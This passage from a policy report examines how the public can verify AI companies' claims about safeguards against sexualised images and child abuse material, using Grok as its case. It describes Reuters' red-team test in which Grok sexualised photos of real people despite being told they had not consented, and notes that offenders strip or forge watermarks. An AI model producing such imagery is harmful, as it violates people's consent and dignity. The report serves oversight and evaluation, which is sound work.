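Retests confirmed part of the improvement. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall must have come before the second announcement, so it can't show whether the second set of restrictions worked. Conger and colleagues provide better evidence. They found about a week later that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

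The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, where results were much worse. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews (2026). The conversations researchers can find may be unusual, so this does not show that most people use Grok this way. But AI Forensics also identified images of people it suspected were minors, which it reported to French regulators. A safeguard that worked across the whole service would have stopped these images.

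Reuters ran the most careful direct test. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, saying that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

- From 14 to 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of the 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was especially vulnerable.
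- On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%).
- ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time.

The drop from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of a fix. If the requests were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The comparison with other chatbots is much stronger evidence, and it suggests that current technology can refuse such requests.

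This was a proxy test, because everyone in the photographs was an adult who had in fact agreed to take part. It shows that Grok would sexualise a real person even when told that the person had not consented, but not how it would have treated a photograph of a child, which the reporters could not lawfully have tested in the same way.

Removing the existing images was also slow. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public, Holyrood reports. Even where X had removed a post, the image file remained available at its own web address, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, WIRED found that Grok's website was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

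X's claim to have restricted Grok's public account was therefore mostly true, but anyone who took it as a claim about Grok in general would have been badly misled. A retest should cover every place where people can use the model, including those the company left out of its announcement.

### Red teaming under contract

A hired red team can find a weakness before the public does. The developer can give the team an unreleased version of the system and switch off individual filters to see which one fails. For Grok, outsiders began measuring only after people had been harmed.

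When a company says "outside experts tested our model," those experts may have had anything from two days with the finished product to months with full access. Outsiders know that Thorn red-teams for OpenAI but know very little about the results, so the arrangement is weak public evidence even if the testing is excellent.

Contracts could fix much of this by letting the testers publish a short opinion without the company's approval and requiring the company to pay the full fee whatever they find. Kale and colleagues want assessments to be free from the influence of other incentives, such as product deadlines. A red team hired two weeks before a launch is likely to feel that pressure, since a serious finding would delay the launch.

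### Inside audits and independent auditors

An auditor with inside access can examine what outside tests can't reveal, such as how often a filter misses harmful requests, how long repairs took, and whether managers acted on warnings. Much of what the public knows about these matters at xAI came from journalists. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that the company ignored internal warnings as it embraced sexual material. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which an auditor could easily have learned from the company.

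No company appears to have published a full inside audit of its safeguards against CSAM. Kale and colleagues give two reasons such audits are difficult. Most methods assess a single model, but the safety of a service also depends on its filters, its staff and how people use it. Companies may also have little incentive to grant access, because an audit can expose trade secrets and users' private conversations, and a bad result can become evidence against the company.

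Some companies resist outside research. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexual images made without consent. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. A small research group might reasonably decide not to investigate such a company because it could not afford a lawsuit.

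The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The platform chooses the auditor, who therefore has a reason to please it. An auditor could also accept the platform's own list of what belongs to its service. If X's auditor had done that, even a thorough audit could have left out Grok.

Both funding and advocacy can threaten independence. Thorn and the institute behind Common Sense Media's tests receive money from some of the companies they report on. AI Forensics lists three foundations as its funders, but it campaigns for stricter rules, which gives it a reason to stress bad results. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave few people who understand both AI and child abuse.

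A better approach is for a regulator to choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company, and for the auditor to decide which products to examine. Where that is impossible, matching findings from groups with different interests are a good substitute. For example, nobody has to trust CCDH completely to believe that Grok produced sexualised images on a huge scale, because a newspaper and a separate non-profit found the same thing with their own methods.

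### What regulators can demand

Regulators can demand answers that a company would not give voluntarily, but the public may never see them. Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January and, after welcoming the restrictions on Grok, kept it open to find out what had gone wrong. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue.

In October, Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom had found that some users could view pornography on X without verifying their age. X changed its systems to fix this, and Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Ofcom does not appear to have reached a decision on the sexualised images by early December.

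According to the same announcement, X had met the targets it agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of hate and terrorist content more quickly, but Ofcom was still concerned about how X dealt with that content. A company can review every report within a day and still make the wrong decision about many of them. A regulator that sets a target for how quickly a developer repairs its safeguards should also test whether the repairs work.

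Someone used Britain's freedom of information law to request X's answers to Ofcom. Ofcom refused, citing an exemption for information that another law forbids it to disclose. The exemption is absolute, so Ofcom did not have to weigh the public interest. Companies may answer more frankly if they know their answers will stay private, but outsiders then learn nothing until the regulator makes its decision.

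Australia's eSafety has been more open in at least one case, since its published letters to GitHub show its questions and the company's objections. It can also send notices that companies must answer by law, and in October 2025 it sent them to four makers of companion chatbots.

The European Commission announced its investigation of X and Grok on 26 January 2026, and the investigation was still open on 3 December. That day the Commission reached a preliminary view in another case under the same law, opened in April 2024, about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) criticises Meta for failing to assess tactics that scammers used repeatedly, and for leaving the risk largely unchanged through four annual reports.

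Meta can still contest the findings, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The case shows that the Commission will judge the quality of a risk assessment as well as check that one exists, which is encouraging for the investigation of Grok. But if that investigation takes as long as Meta's, even preliminary findings would not arrive until the second half of 2028, and xAI will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

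The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions without first accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include making false claims about safeguards. A law professor told Reuters that xAI could face an FTC case over Grok but that action by a state was more likely. California's attorney general had opened an investigation of xAI in January.

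States can also require regular disclosure. A 2025 California law will require companion chatbot operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. A high count could mean that many users were in distress, that the chatbot was good at noticing distress, or that it gave out a hotline number too readily. The state would need to check a sample of conversations to tell these explanations apart.

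Without clear standards, compulsory disclosure can also produce the vague answers that Kale and colleagues warn about. In its reports under the Digital Services Act, for example, X wrote that the controls for CSAM "are assessed to be managed", which would be hard to prove false because it does not say what the controls should achieve. A regulator could require a list of every feature that can generate images, the number of tests of each, and the worst result. An omission such as that of Grok would then clearly breach the requirement.

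### Evidence from lawsuits

People who sue a developer can usually demand internal messages, test results and records of training data, and can question staff under oath. This can uncover more than a regulator's questionnaire, because the plaintiffs' lawyers have a strong incentive to find what the company left out.

Plaintiffs suing xAI claim that the company trained Grok on CSAM and failed to adopt what one complaint calls "industry-standard guardrails". Neither claim has been proven. If the cases continue, xAI may have to disclose how it filtered its data, which no outsider could establish by testing Grok.

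A judge may keep such evidence secret, which would be right for details of how people defeated the safeguards. Lawsuits reach only companies that someone can find and sue, so they are of little use against anonymous people who share specialised models. Companies that fear a lawsuit may also write less down, leaving future auditors with worse records.

### Why reports to NCMEC are poor evidence of safety

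The number of reports a company sends to NCMEC seems a natural measure of safety. But it depends on how hard a company looks as well as on how much abuse there is. In this invented example, the less safe service appears safer:

| | Illegal images made | Share detected | Reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Service B | 5,000 | 4% | 200 |

An open-weight model used on people's own computers might generate no reports at all.

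Published national totals are also easy to misread. Suriyakumar and colleagues give 4,700 reports of AI-generated CSAM for 2023 and 67,000 for 2024, which match NCMEC's annual figures for reports linked to generative AI. Kale and colleagues give only 7,000 for "2023-2024", compared with more than 440,000 in the first half of 2025. NCMEC counted 6,835 reports in the first half of 2024 and 440,419 in the first half of 2025, so the 7,000 is almost certainly a mislabeled figure for the first half of 2024.

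| Period | Reports linked to generative AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| First half of 2024 | 6,835 |
| All of 2024 | 67,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 440,419 |
| All of 2025, with Amazon's reports on training data | About 1.5 million |
| All of 2025, without them | About 400,000 |

The figure for the first half of 2025 is higher than the last figure in the table, which covers the whole year. Unless NCMEC later reclassified some reports, at least 40,000 of the 440,419 reports must have come from Amazon's checks of its training data. Those reports were about existing CSAM that Amazon found while collecting the data, and they don't show whether anyone used AI to make more.

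Reports rose 22-fold from 2024 to 2025 with Amazon's included and sixfold without them. Comparing the two half-years gives a 64-fold rise. All three figures are correct, so anyone who quotes one should say which reports it includes. Even the sixfold rise may partly reflect changes in reporting. About 60,000 of the 67,000 reports in 2024 came in the second half of the year, nearly nine times as many as in the first. Offenders may have become much more active, or a few large companies may have changed how they detect or label material.

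The counts would be more useful if companies separated CSAM in training data, user uploads, requests for CSAM, and images their own models generated. The last group is the most relevant to a model's safety. Readers would also need to know how much people use the service and how much its detectors miss.

### Trace images back to the model that made them

Kale and colleagues suggest that investigators trace AI-generated CSAM in circulation back to the model that made it. This measure would depend less on what companies choose to look for. If a model's images keep turning up, its safeguards are failing in practice, whatever its test scores. The measure would also cover open-weight models, which never appear in a provider's own records.

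A hotline or police force would have to trace the images to the AI system that made them, because few others are legally allowed to hold such images. It could look for a label in the file's data or a watermark in the picture. Police can also examine the software on a seized computer, which is stronger evidence but covers only offenders they have caught. An offender's account of which system they used is weak evidence.

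Offenders remove labels and watermarks, and editing part of a picture can destroy a watermark. With open-weight models, people can change the software so that it never adds one. Watermarks that are harder to remove also tend to be easier to copy onto other pictures, according to Kale and colleagues. Someone could copy a developer's watermark to blame that developer for a picture its system didn't make.

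Uneven survival of watermarks could make a comparison between models misleading. Suppose a hotline traces 60 images to model A and 240 to model B. If A's watermark survives on 20% of the images in circulation and B's on 80%, the true totals are the same:

60 ÷ 0.2 = 300 and 240 ÷ 0.8 = 300.

The developer of model B would look four times worse because it had built a better watermark. To avoid punishing it, the hotline would need to estimate how often each watermark survives, which researchers can measure on lawful pictures, and adjust for the number of people using each model. Until it does both, tracing is better for alerting a developer to a failure than for ranking developers. One confirmed image is enough to show that a safeguard failed, and the developer can start looking for the cause.

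Surveys of children measure the outcome more directly because they do not depend on anyone detecting an image. Kale and colleagues cite surveys in which one in 17 American teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nudes, and 13% of American victims of sexual extortion said the offender had used AI. In an Australian survey, 41% of young victims of sexual extortion said someone had digitally altered the material used to threaten them.

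Victims often cannot tell how someone made a picture, and few would know which model it came from. Researchers therefore can't use surveys to check a particular developer's claims, but surveys could show whether all the safeguards together are reducing harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 5% in the share of teenagers affected, researchers would need to question about 8,000 teenagers before the change and another 8,000 after it.
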